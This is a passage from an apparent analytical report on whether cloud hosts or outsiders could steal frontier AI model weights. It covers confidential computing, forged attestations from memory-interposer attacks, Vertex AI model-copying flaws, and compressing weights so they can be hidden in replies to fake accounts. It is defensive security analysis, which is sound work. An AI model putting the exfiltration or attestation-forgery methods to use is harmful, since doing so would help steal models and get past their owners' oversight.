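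The paper leaves out the links between accelerators, a serious omission for a frontier model, whose weights are split across many chips. During inference these links mainly carry intermediate results, but connected GPUs can also read each other's memory directly, so whoever controls the links might be able to access the weights.

Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, explain that with NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, which include the H100 and H200, a customer who wanted several protected GPUs had to take the whole connected group, and the links between them counted as private because nobody else was using them. Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts traffic on the links and lets a provider split a server into protected groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. But the provider's software still sets up the groups and routes the traffic, and Yin and Wang found that the customer can't verify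 that software or its routing tables through attestation. They demonstrated no theft through this gap, and the encryption should limit what misdirected traffic reveals.

Sources also disagree about whether the GPU's own memory is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid describe the weights as encrypted there, while Yin and Wang say that access controls block outside reads but the memory itself isn't encrypted. Yin and Wang's account is more convincing because it rests on a detailed analysis of the hardware, and because calculations inside the GPU ran at 99.8% of normal speed, as one would expect if the chip weren't decrypting data at every read. The difference matters if a thief can connect equipment to the memory.

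### Which chips support it

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Hopper, Blackwell and its newest generation, Rubin, as supporting confidential computing. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, encrypts every connection between them. NVIDIA calls it the first trusted execution environment (TEE) to cover a whole rack. That would allow a much larger model to run inside one protected boundary.

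Google has extended its security hardware to its TPU accelerators, starting with the sixth generation, Trillium. Google says these machines run only attested software, give administrators no access to it, and check each other's attestations before exchanging data. It describes these protections as part of Private AI Compute, a service in which it runs its own models on users' personal data. According to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025), the service relies on a TEE based on AMD hardware. Google's description doesn't establish that an outside developer renting TPUs gets the same protection for its weights. Google also rents out NVIDIA GPUs in protected machines, including its Confidential G4 virtual machines.

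Amazon's public security argument for its Trainium and Inferentia chips relies on the Nitro System, which restricts what administrators can do. This approach is closest to treating the whole virtual machine as the TEE. Amazon doesn't appear to have published a design in which the accelerator itself decrypts the weights and signs an attestation.

Even when a chip supports confidential computing, a cloud may not offer it and developers may not turn it on. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists eleven companies adopting NVIDIA's version, including Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI. The list omits both Amazon and Google, but it is incomplete, since Google does offer NVIDIA's version.

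### How much it slows a model down

Developers have sometimes had good reason to worry about speed. Older tests on Hopper GPUs found that the slowdown came mainly from moving data between the processor and the GPU. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports this pattern on the H200, with a large slowdown for small batches of short requests that shrinks as the GPU has more calculation to do. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites a study by Martínez Ibarra and colleagues in which unprotected machines handled more requests and switched between models faster than protected ones.

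In 2026, Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same Blackwell server with protection on and off. They found that each task the processor sent to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer with protection on, because the commands travel over an encrypted channel. One 9-billion-parameter model needed about 185 such tasks for every step of output. That adds roughly 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5, and the model's measured speed fell by a third.

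Much of this slowdown comes from software written for unprotected GPUs. If the inference software records the tasks in advance and submits them together, it incurs the 12-microsecond delay far less often. In a synthetic test, this cut the protected GPU's time from 2.41 times normal to 1.04 times. The overhead of encrypting traffic between GPUs is harder to remove. Encryption reduced link capacity by about 10 to 18%, which matters most when a model is split across many chips and gives short answers.

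| Hardware and model | Software | Loss of speed | Test by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One B200, Qwen3-8B | As shipped | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200, Qwen2.5-72B | Patched | Usually about 1%, at worst 6.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Four B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 | Tuned | About 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 | Tuned | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B300, Qwen3.6-27B | Default settings | 21% | Yin and Wang |
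| One B300, Qwen3.6-27B | One setting changed | 9% | Yin and Wang |

The 9% loss in the last row comes mostly from the changed setting, which also slows an unprotected GPU. On the same setting, the protected GPU was only about 1% slower than an unprotected one. An operator still loses the 9% because without protection it would have chosen the faster setting. Yin and Wang measured bigger losses, up to 27%, in models that activate only some of their parameters for each word. They also found that loading the 120-billion-parameter *gpt-oss* model took 287 seconds with the default software and 8.4 seconds with a loader they designed for protected GPUs.

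Both pairs of researchers work for confidential computing companies, Confidential.ai and Phala, so independent tests would be useful. Yin and Wang's headline figures come from single runs, and neither pair tested whether the protection works.

The tests also covered only one server. Eight B200s have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory, enough for a trillion parameters at 8 bits each. Anthropic has said that its weights take up several terabytes, so its largest models would need more than one such server. Asad and Grunseid expect protection to be harder across servers but didn't measure it. For a model that fits in one well-configured server, speed is no longer a good reason to go without protection.

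### Approving the software

Attestation lets the KMS verify which program is running, but the developer has to check beforehand whether that program is safe. Suppose the provider builds the inference software and adds a few lines that write the weights to a drive. If the developer approves that version, the hardware will correctly report that the approved program is running, and the KMS will release the key.

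Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend giving both companies access to the source code, so that the developer can check that it doesn't leak the weights and the provider can check that it doesn't leak customers' data. They also need to know that the finished program matches the source. With a reproducible build, each company compiles the code separately and gets an identical file, so an added function would show up as a difference. Every stage has to be reproducible, from compiling the program to packaging it for the TEE. Otherwise, specialists can use analysis tools to compare the finished program with the source, which is slower and less certain.

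Most inference software also includes a lot of code written by others, such as the Linux kernel and the PyTorch machine-learning library. A flaw in any of it could let the host take over the program inside the TEE. The paper recommends removing every unnecessary component and auditing the rest. The tools used to build the program need the same care. In 2016, researchers showed that build tools for Intel's SGX, an earlier TEE, were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

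Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), the post that accompanied the paper, describes a way to keep the sensitive program small. Only a simple loader can decrypt the weights and use the accelerator. The rest of the inference software stays outside the loader, where engineers can change it often without affecting the protection. The loader runs a program on the accelerator only if Anthropic's build server has signed it, and signing requires review by more than one engineer. Otherwise, someone could run a program that returned the weights as if they were ordinary output.

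Old versions of the software are a particular danger. If version 12 has a flaw that version 13 fixes, a thief can start version 12 again. Its attestation is genuine, so a KMS that still approves version 12 will release the key, and the thief can then use the flaw to read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" (an enclave is a TEE). The developer can prevent it by removing a version from the KMS's approved list as soon as anyone discovers a flaw in it.

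That doesn't help with a server that is already running version 12, because the weights are in its memory. The developer can ask the provider to shut the server down, but a hostile provider could leave it running and exploit the flaw. Any serious flaw in a deployed version may therefore expose the current model permanently, however quickly the developer updates its software. This is a good reason to have very little code inside the TEE.

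### Whose key signs the attestation

The KMS accepts an attestation because its signature traces back to a root key. Anyone who controls the root key could sign a false attestation that approved software in a TEE is requesting the data key, when the request really comes from an ordinary program. The KMS would then release the data key, and the rest of the design would no longer protect the weights.

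Pattern Labs and Anthropic make the provider responsible for guaranteeing that the root key hasn't leaked and that the hardware measures software correctly. That works if the attacker is a technician or an outside hacker, because the provider's management wants to stop them too. If management is the attacker, the developer is relying on guarantees from the company it is trying to keep away from the weights.

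Amazon is in this position with Nitro, because it designs the hardware, writes the hypervisor and controls the attestation. Google is in a similar position with TPUs. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* describes enclaves that help enforce isolation "against Google's administrative privileges". That helps against a Google administrator, but Google also designs the TPU and Titan, the chip that serves as the system's root of trust. AMD's role in the TEE may make attestations harder to fake, since Google presumably doesn't have AMD's keys, but AMD can't vouch for what happens on a TPU.

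Anthropic's proposed loader uses a trusted platform module (TPM), a component that measures each stage of start-up, as its root of trust. On a rented virtual machine, the TPM is often software supplied by the provider. A developer would need to know who holds its signing key before relying on its measurements to guard against that provider.

Attestation gives stronger protection when the chip maker and the host are different companies. On Asad and Grunseid's server, Intel's hardware signs the evidence about the processor and software, and NVIDIA's signs the evidence about the GPU. Each signature can be traced to its manufacturer. To forge this evidence, a cloud company would need the manufacturers' help or keys extracted from genuine chips. The developer still has to trust Intel and NVIDIA, but neither company has physical access to the machine.

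NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* sets out who has to be trusted with what when a proprietary model runs on another company's hardware.

| Party | Trusted to | Has no access to |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Define the approved software and the rules for releasing the key | The customer's infrastructure and stored data |
| Host | Keep the machines available and start the software correctly | Unencrypted weights, keys or the memory in use |
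| Supplier of the confidential computing software | Provide correct measurements and fix flaws | The model's key, unless it runs the key-release service |
| Key-release authority | Enforce the rules and record each release | The host's administration, by default |

The table in NVIDIA's document has no separate entry for the chip maker, although every other party depends on the maker's root key. Otherwise, the table's division is much clearer than a promise that a provider's staff will behave. Even if a host's management orders its engineers to change the hypervisor, inspect the drives or log in to the server, none of these actions should reveal the weights.

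But NVIDIA doesn't promise to protect against physical attacks, side channels (clues such as timing or power use that can reveal what a chip is doing), or a compromised key-release administrator. The executive in Habryka's scenario uses a physical attack, sending a team to tamper with the server. NVIDIA's hardware therefore protects better against a provider's logical access than against its physical access. Google claims more for its TPU machines, which it says are "hardened against physical exfiltration of data", but it both designs and hosts those machines.

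### Proprietary models on other companies' hardware

Google is the clearest example of a developer using this technology for a frontier model outside its own buildings. In April 2025, NVIDIA announced that Google would offer its Gemini models on customers' premises, running on Blackwell GPUs with confidential computing. A year later, NVIDIA said the models were in preview on Google Distributed Cloud, which customers can run where they keep their most sensitive data. This is close to the arrangement in NVIDIA's trust model, since the developer, the host and the chip maker are separate parties.

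The companies mostly advertise that the system protects customers' prompts and the data used to adapt the model. The 2025 announcement adds that model owners can "protect against unauthorized access or tampering". Google is willing to put Gemini in other people's server rooms, which suggests that it considers the overall risk acceptable, but that judgment also depends on contracts and on which customers it accepts. A bank or ministry would usually be less able to attack a GPU than Amazon or Microsoft. Assessing the protection against a capable host would require knowing who controls the release of keys and which physical attacks Google has tested.

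Apple is doing something similar in the cloud with its Private Cloud Compute service, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. In 2026, NVIDIA announced that the service was expanding beyond Apple's data centres to Blackwell GPUs in Google Cloud. Apple has a strong reason to hide its users' requests from Google, but less reason to hide the weights, because Google helped build the models. The deployment is therefore evidence that the technology can protect users' data at a large host, but weaker evidence that developers trust it with their most valuable secrets.

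Cohere, a smaller developer, offers an encrypted version of its model-hosting service. Its *Security Model* says that without confidential computing, the infrastructure provider "can read anything in host memory". This directly confirms one of Habryka's technical premises for ordinary servers. Cohere, too, promises to protect prompts and responses.

These services suggest that demand for privacy may fund much of the work needed to protect weights, a connection made in the LessWrong post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. The post gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private clouds by mid-2027, and notes that such systems could decrypt the weights only inside the protected boundary. A developer would have to design for that, since a system can hide a customer's prompts from the host without hiding the model.

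### What the paper implies about Claude's hosts

The paper alone is only weak evidence for Habryka's inference that the data centres running Claude fell short of its recommendations. According to the paper, confidential computing products from Amazon, Google and Microsoft already offered some of the guarantees it recommends.

Anthropic's accompanying post is much better evidence. The company wrote that it was building a system based on the loader design but was still early in the work, and that not all accelerators fully supported confidential computing. It said it would depend on its providers to secure the data centre buildings and the hypervisor until the features needed to share encrypted memory with an accelerator were well established.

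The system Anthropic was building in June 2025 would therefore not, at first, have protected the weights from the provider. Anthropic said it would trust the provider to secure the building and the hypervisor, so the system would not have stopped an executive who controlled both. Anthropic's statement also weakens Kasten's reply that Claude's weights were inside a locked-down TEE. Even if they were, Anthropic's description suggests that the TEE depended on the provider's good behaviour.

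Habryka's conclusion was therefore probably right for at least some of Claude's hosts when Anthropic published the post, though dependence on a provider's security doesn't show how easily that provider could steal the weights. The conclusion is less certain for November 2025, when Habryka wrote. In a comment on *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Anthropic's Jason Clinton said that the company extended its ASL-3 protections to every cloud environment and couldn't discuss specific partnerships. He didn't claim that the hardware hid the weights from its owners.

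The post is also less informative about 2026. The Azure-hosted version of Claude now runs on Blackwell Ultra GPUs, which support confidential computing with a modest loss of speed. Anthropic could have turned it on there, but we can't conclude that it has from the hardware alone.

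## Experiments that attacked the protections

If Anthropic has turned on confidential computing at Azure, the protection this gives against Microsoft depends on how well the hardware resists attacks by someone who can open the server. In September and October 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that broke the protection on Intel and AMD processors: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory.

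The attacks exploit a weakness in how server processors encrypt memory. If a processor writes the same data to the same address twice, it produces the same encrypted text both times. Someone watching the memory traffic can't decrypt it but can recognise repeated values, and enough matches can reveal a secret key. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note in *TEE.fail* that Intel's older protection for PCs was stronger. Intel weakened it on servers to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

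| Attack | Protection and memory tested | Access needed | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | The motherboard and privileged software | Under €50 | Power to read and change SGX-protected memory, and a way into AMD-protected virtual machines |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | The memory slots | Under $1,000 | The key that signs SGX attestations |
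| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | A memory slot and the operating system | Under $1,000 | The key behind SGX and TDX attestations, and signing keys from an AMD-protected virtual machine |

SEV-SNP is AMD's counterpart to Intel's TDX, and DDR5 is the newer generation of server memory.

Researchers at KU Leuven built Battering RAM with colleagues in Birmingham. The university says the attack leaves no trace and names data centre maintenance staff and governments as possible attackers. Intel and AMD had blocked the team's 2024 attack, BadRAM, with software updates. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update can block Battering RAM, and they published everything needed to build the board.

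According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, WireTap took under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15 minutes. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) gives an estimate of three minutes for TEE.fail. Neither TEE.fail estimate includes the work of developing the attack. Earlier research had put the cost of the equipment for such attacks at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron.

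Neither Intel nor AMD treated these attacks as evidence of a fault in its products. Intel said that its memory encryption offers only limited confidentiality against physical attackers, and that it didn't plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. It also pointed to an integrity feature on newer processors that gives some extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept this position in its *TEE.fail* (2025). In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), AMD said it planned no mitigations, and it repeated this four weeks later in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

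### A forged attestation and the developer's key

The stolen signing keys matter more to an AI developer than the memory contents do, because a thief can use them to forge an attestation. Unless the developer's key management service makes further checks, it will accept the forgery and send the data key to an ordinary computer. A provider already stores the encrypted weights, so it could then decrypt them without using a GPU.

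No one appears to have tried this on an AI developer's KMS, but researchers have done something very similar. The Ritual employee reports that the WireTap team used a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain system. The network then sent them the secret seed that protects its data. The TEE.fail researchers forged an attestation containing nonsensical measurements, and it still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

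Requiring a second signature from the GPU doesn't necessarily help. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, while running the work with no protection. They did this against dstack, a toolkit from the confidential computing company Phala, so a key management service that ties the GPU more firmly to the processor might catch the substitution. But separating the chip maker from the host protects the weights less than it seems to, because the host can extract a signing key from a chip it owns.

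The usual remedy is to check where the machine is. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only processors known to be in secure buildings, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes tying an attestation to a known data centre. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes an endorsement from the organisation that runs the machine. These checks would stop a thief who buys a server and attacks it at home, but not the provider, because a machine in the provider's own building passes them.

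An approved list of processors still makes the provider's task harder, because the provider has to attack a processor on the list and can't use a key extracted from a spare server in its laboratory. A developer that runs the KMS might also notice an unexpected key release in its log. But the provider decides when servers restart for maintenance, so it could probably disguise its request for the key as an ordinary restart.

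### "Out of scope" when the provider owns the building

When a vendor declares physical attacks out of scope, customers have to get that protection from someone else. Most cloud customers rely on the provider's guards, locked doors and staff checks, which work well against outsiders. These measures can't protect a developer from the provider itself, because the provider controls them. TEE.fail advises that users "must ensure they trust their cloud", but a developer would adopt confidential inference mainly to avoid having to trust it.

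NVIDIA has been less consistent than Intel and AMD. In its trust model for proprietary models, NVIDIA does not promise protection against physical attacks. But *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) includes "basic physical attacks" among the threats NVIDIA aims to stop, and excludes only sophisticated ones. It gives interposers on DDR memory as an example of an attack the system should withstand. However, the GPU relies on an Intel or AMD processor to protect that memory, and both companies exclude this attack from the threats they defend against.

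Vendors sometimes release mitigations for attacks that they exclude from their threat models, but customers can't count on it. AMD classed another physical attack as outside its threat model in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* but still released mitigations in December 2025. For TEE.fail, however, Intel has said that it can't change the memory encryption on existing processors through an update, so those machines will stay vulnerable for as long as providers use them.

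Some exclusions also cover attacks that a host can carry out in software. AMD's *TDXRay* discusses a tool that lets the host trace which parts of memory a confidential virtual machine uses. AMD considers these techniques known, documented and out of scope for its own product. Such tracing probably wouldn't expose the weights, because memory access patterns don't directly reveal the stored values. They could reveal parts of the model's architecture or something about customers' prompts.

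Other software attacks are more serious. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The chip derives its attestation keys from this secret, so anyone who has it could presumably forge attestations without an interposer. The Ritual employee describes another attack, BadAML, in which a host reads and changes a virtual machine's encrypted memory by using the start-up tables it supplies to that machine. The security company Edgeless Systems reproduced it on an AMD server. Unlike WireTap, a software attack needs no team in the data hall, so fewer people would have to know about it. Vendors can often patch software flaws, but a hostile provider could leave the patch uninstalled. The KMS can refuse keys to unpatched machines only if their attestations are genuine.

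### From the laboratory to a guarded data centre

The physical attacks show that memory encryption won't reliably stop someone with physical access to the server and that the equipment is cheap, but not how hard it is to get that access. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. *TEE Anchor* also describes guarded data centres as more resistant to these attacks.

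TEE.fail requires control of the operating system as well as physical access to the server, and a technician without a login has only the physical access. The server would also normally have to be off while the technician fitted the interposer, and somebody might ask why it had gone down. For a lone technician, these obstacles may be most of the difficulty. At a provider that keeps its administrators out of the data halls and its technicians off the systems, the attack would probably take at least two people.

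A team working for the provider's management has none of these problems, because it can enter the building, control the operating system, take the server offline and give the monitoring staff an explanation. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence that a provider could steal the weights than that one of its technicians could.

The remaining obstacle is that many people would know about an interposer attack, which is why the Ritual employee calls it "loud" and quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's confidential computing. Glaze thinks that removing the host from the circle of trust is a bad goal, because no security layer is perfect and one whistleblower could ruin a provider that stole from its customers. In her view, the technology is meant to make it too expensive to force a provider to disclose customers' data. Her argument is close to Hodak's about deterrence, and both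 concern how likely theft is, not whether it is possible.

The post treats secret legal orders as a greater concern. It reports that in 2023 the US government issued over 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. Such a letter probably couldn't compel a provider to extract a model's weights, but a state with broader powers might issue an order that did. The post also speculates that Intel and AMD keep the root keys for their processors, which would give a government a second company to compel. There is no public evidence that any government has done this.

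### Weights in the accelerator's memory

No one appears to have publicly recovered a large model's weights from an accelerator's memory. The interposers in these experiments fit between a processor and memory modules that plug into slots. A data centre GPU's main memory is in the same package as the chip, so there is no slot for an interposer. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing*, a set of personal technical notes, lists opening the package or probing the memory inside it as out of scope and physically destructive. The notes also say that data inside the GPU's protected memory is unencrypted, which agrees with Yin and Wang's analysis. A laboratory that could probe the package without destroying it might therefore read the weights directly.

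The closest published result seems to be HyperTheft. Unmitigated Risk's timeline of attacks says it extracted model weights in 2024 by studying patterns in encrypted data. This shows that weights can leak through this kind of weakness, but not that the method would work on a trillion parameters spread across many GPUs.

The links between GPUs are another possible target, at least on Hopper. Nertney and Mandakolathur confirm that a protected eight-GPU Hopper server doesn't encrypt traffic between its GPUs, but nobody seems to have demonstrated stealing weights this way.

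The lack of a published attack on GPU memory is only modest evidence that the memory is safe. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece the system together from fragmented documentation, because the kernel module was the system's only open-source component. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* also describes the system as proprietary and difficult to inspect. Both teams reported security findings to NVIDIA. A provider that can get the KMS to release the key doesn't need to attack GPU memory.

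### When one customer reaches another's models

Researchers have also looked for ways to get past the software that separates users of a shared AI platform. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found two flaws in Google's Vertex AI and described them in *ModeLeak*. One let a user with permission to run custom training jobs access far more of a project's data than intended. The same flaw also gave the researchers access to some of Google's restricted internal software packages, though they couldn't tell how serious that was.

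The second flaw let an attacker use a malicious model to steal other models. The researchers uploaded an altered model to their own test project and deployed it. Through it, they could copy every other model deployed in the project, including the adapters of fine-tuned language models. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that customises a larger model. Google didn't let customers export these language models through its ordinary controls. It fixed both flaws after Palo Alto Networks reported them.

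The researchers didn't report reaching another company's project or the weights of the large base models. But a real attacker could publish a poisoned model and wait for someone at the target company to deploy it. A container escape, in which a program breaks out of the compartment isolating it from the rest of the machine, could be worse because the host handles decrypted weights during ordinary inference.

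These flaws mostly help outsiders, who start with a customer's access and need a way to get more. Google, as the provider, already runs the platform and holds the permissions that the researchers had to steal. Fixing the flaws makes it harder for a criminal to steal weights through Vertex AI but doesn't reduce Google's access.

### Shrinking the weights to get them out

An outsider who reaches decrypted weights still has to move them. Sending a 1-terabyte file over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 2.2 hours. Compressing the file to one-sixteenth of its size would reduce that to a little over 8 minutes, and compressing it to one-hundredth would reduce it to 80 seconds.

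Those ratios come from Brown and colleagues. A thief can compress a model more aggressively than a developer would because the stolen copy doesn't have to run immediately. The researchers' method replaces groups of weights with entries from a small shared table, then repeats this on the remaining errors. After the theft, the thief rebuilds the model and retrains it briefly to recover some of the lost quality. The researchers tested the result with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

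| Model | Bits per parameter | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 7.9 times | 55.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 13.9 times | 54.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 27.6 times | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5.3 times | 65.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7.1 times | 61.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 10.5 times | 48.5% |

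The smaller model's results support the claim of 16-fold compression fairly well, although 1.15 bits per parameter is a 14-fold reduction. The larger model did much worse, losing about half its advantage over guessing when compressed 10.5-fold. This may be because the researchers retrained it on only 50 million tokens (pieces of text), compared with 1 billion for the smaller model. The claim of 100-fold compression depends on a 70-billion-parameter model whose compressed weights stayed close to the originals, but the researchers never tested whether the compressed model still worked.

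The ratios also start from 16 bits per parameter, but many developers serve models at 8 or fewer. If the 1-terabyte file holds a trillion parameters at 8 bits each, cutting them to 1.15 bits makes it only 7 times smaller, and the transfer takes 19 minutes instead of 8. A model stored at 4.5 bits per parameter, like *gpt-oss*, would become about 4 times smaller.

A thief trying to avoid notice would have to send data much more slowly than a gigabit per second. Brown and colleagues imagine a server that inspects all outgoing traffic, so the thief hides data in replies to as many as 200,000 fake accounts, using a tenth of each reply. For a model with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits, sending the whole file through text replies alone would take about 6,000 days, or 188 days with 32-fold compression. If each account also receives one image a day, those times fall to 118 days and about 4 days.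 With a 0.1% chance of detection per day, compression raises the chance of success with text alone from 0.2% to 83%. But none of the models they tested on MMLU was compressed as much as 32-fold.

A limit on outgoing traffic helps against an outsider by slowing the theft. If the limit leaves a thief only 1 megabit per second, sending out a terabyte of uncompressed weights takes 93 days. Compressing the weights to 1.15 bits per parameter cuts this to 13 days, which still gives the developer time to notice. An inference server mostly sends out short answers, so the developer can set a low limit without disrupting its service.

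The limit on outgoing data does little against a provider that controls the network. The provider can exempt one server from it, or copy the weights to another machine in the same building. A provider that has obtained the data key doesn't need to move the weights, because it already stores the encrypted file and can decrypt it with the key, which is typically 32 bytes long. An insider can also copy the weights directly to a drive without using the network. At an assumed writing speed of 1 gigabyte per second, copying a terabyte takes about 17 minutes.

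### Making a stolen copy harder to use or easier to trace

Brown and colleagues compared three defences that change the weights themselves. The first is extra training that makes the weights harder to compress. It increased the size of the compressed file by only 3 to 10%, so a theft that took 10 days would take 11 at most.

The second defence regularly rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. The researchers found that a thief could realign the pieces mathematically. They recovered a working layer after tens of training steps, though rebuilding the whole model looked much harder. This defence targets slow thefts and doesn't help against someone who copies all the weights at once.

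The researchers preferred the third defence, a forensic watermark. The developer makes tiny changes to selected weights to record when and where it deployed that copy of the model. Computing the mark for one layer took a tenth of a second on a single GPU. The researchers could still read the whole message without errors after the model was trained further on 1.2 million tokens.

That is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the thief they describe would retrain a stolen model on 1 billion tokens, over 800 times as many. They don't report testing the mark on heavily compressed weights, and they didn't test deliberate attempts to remove it.

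A developer with several hosts could give each one a differently marked copy of the weights. If the weights then appeared online, the mark would show which host's copy had leaked, and perhaps which data centre it came from. This could deter an insider who wants to publish or sell the model. It would do less to deter a provider that kept the copy for its own research, because the developer can't read the mark without obtaining the stolen weights.

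## The record of leaks, thefts and provider breaches

Watermarked weights have already leaked at least once. In January 2024, someone posted a language model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said it was a compressed, watermarked copy of an old Mistral model, leaked by an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer.

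Mistral had given the customer the weights, so the customer's employee was a single insider who didn't need to break into anything. Mistral learned of the leak within days because the file was public. The company didn't name the employee or announce any penalty. Mensch said Mistral had distributed this model quite openly. The leak therefore doesn't show how hard it would be to take a closely guarded one.

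No public report from January 2025 to October 2026 appears to describe anyone stealing a developer's proprietary weights from a hosting provider. In the closest cases, an employee stole other secrets from a provider, and outsiders broke into hosting companies for other reasons.

### An engineer at Google

The best-documented insider at a large cloud company is Linwei Ding, who joined Google in 2019. He worked on software for the GPUs in Google's data centres, which Google also rents to other companies. His job gave him access to confidential documents about the hardware and the software that manages it. The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), says that he uploaded these documents to a personal Google account from May 2022 until May 2023. He first copied the material into a note-taking app on his work laptop, which helped him avoid Google's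 monitoring of file transfers.

Google nearly caught Ding in early December 2023, when it noticed a new batch of uploads. According to The Wire China, an investigator phoned him in China and asked whether he planned to leave the company. Ding said no and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files. The investigator closed the case. Three weeks later, Google received a tip that Ding had pitched his own startup to investors in Beijing. Google searched his older activity only after that tip, and found the earlier uploads 19 months after the first one.

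Google's logs already contained the evidence. Its door records were misleading because a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on December 26, so he downloaded them after signing the statement. The FBI searched his home on January 6, 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

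Ding took designs for chips and data-centre systems. The charges don't mention model weights, and nothing in the case shows that his job let him read Google customers' weights. A few thousand pages are also much easier to hide in ordinary network traffic than a file of several terabytes. But the investigator who accepted his explanation might also have believed an engineer with a plausible reason to copy a large file.

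A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge found too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the judge gave him one day less than 12 months, followed by two years of supervised release, and said the standard range of zero to six months didn't reflect how serious the theft was.

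The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's startup, the incubator MiraclePlus and three firms linked to it. MiraclePlus denies investing in Ding's startup, The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports.

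This gives some support to Hodak's argument that thieves in this industry risk prison. But Ding's sentence was only about as long as the time he spent uploading files. He got caught partly because he advertised his experience at Google to a room full of investors, so a more careful thief could have expected a better chance of not getting caught. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had passed the documents to anyone.

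### A stolen key at Microsoft

In 2023 a Chinese state-backed group known as Storm-0558 read US officials' email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. It had stolen a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign login tokens for consumer accounts. Because of a flaw in how Microsoft checked the tokens, the group could also use the key to forge tokens for business and government accounts. According to a US government review quoted in Help Net Security's *A “cascade” of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes* (2024), this gave the group full access to "essentially any Exchange Online account".

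The group got into the accounts of 22 organisations, according to TechTarget, and The Stack reports that it downloaded 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Fortune (2024) reports that the intrusion began in May and that the State Department discovered it in June. Microsoft had failed to detect the theft of the key. In April 2024 Microsoft still didn't know how the group had obtained the key, so the theft may have gone unnoticed for much longer than a month.

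The Cyber Safety Review Board (2024), the government panel that investigated, blamed "a cascade of security failures at Microsoft" and said the intrusion should never have happened. Microsoft, for example, hadn't replaced the key in seven years. The board called the company's security culture inadequate and made recommendations to Microsoft and other cloud providers. No public prosecution of the hackers appears to have followed.

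Storm-0558, a group with a state's resources, broke into a provider from outside and took email. The breach shows that a state can get deep into one of the companies that now host Claude without the company noticing. It doesn't show that the group could have reached any weights, because the systems that store email aren't the ones that run AI models. Both Storm-0558 and the laboratory attacks that forged attestations relied on stolen signing keys.

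The State Department caught the group by checking detailed logs of who had opened the department's mailboxes, according to BTW Media. A developer whose model runs on Amazon's Bedrock can't do this, because Amazon doesn't let developers see Bedrock's logs. Weights are also easier to steal unnoticed in one respect, because a thief needs to copy them only once, while a spy who wants current email has to keep coming back and may leave a record each time.

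### AI agents at Hugging Face
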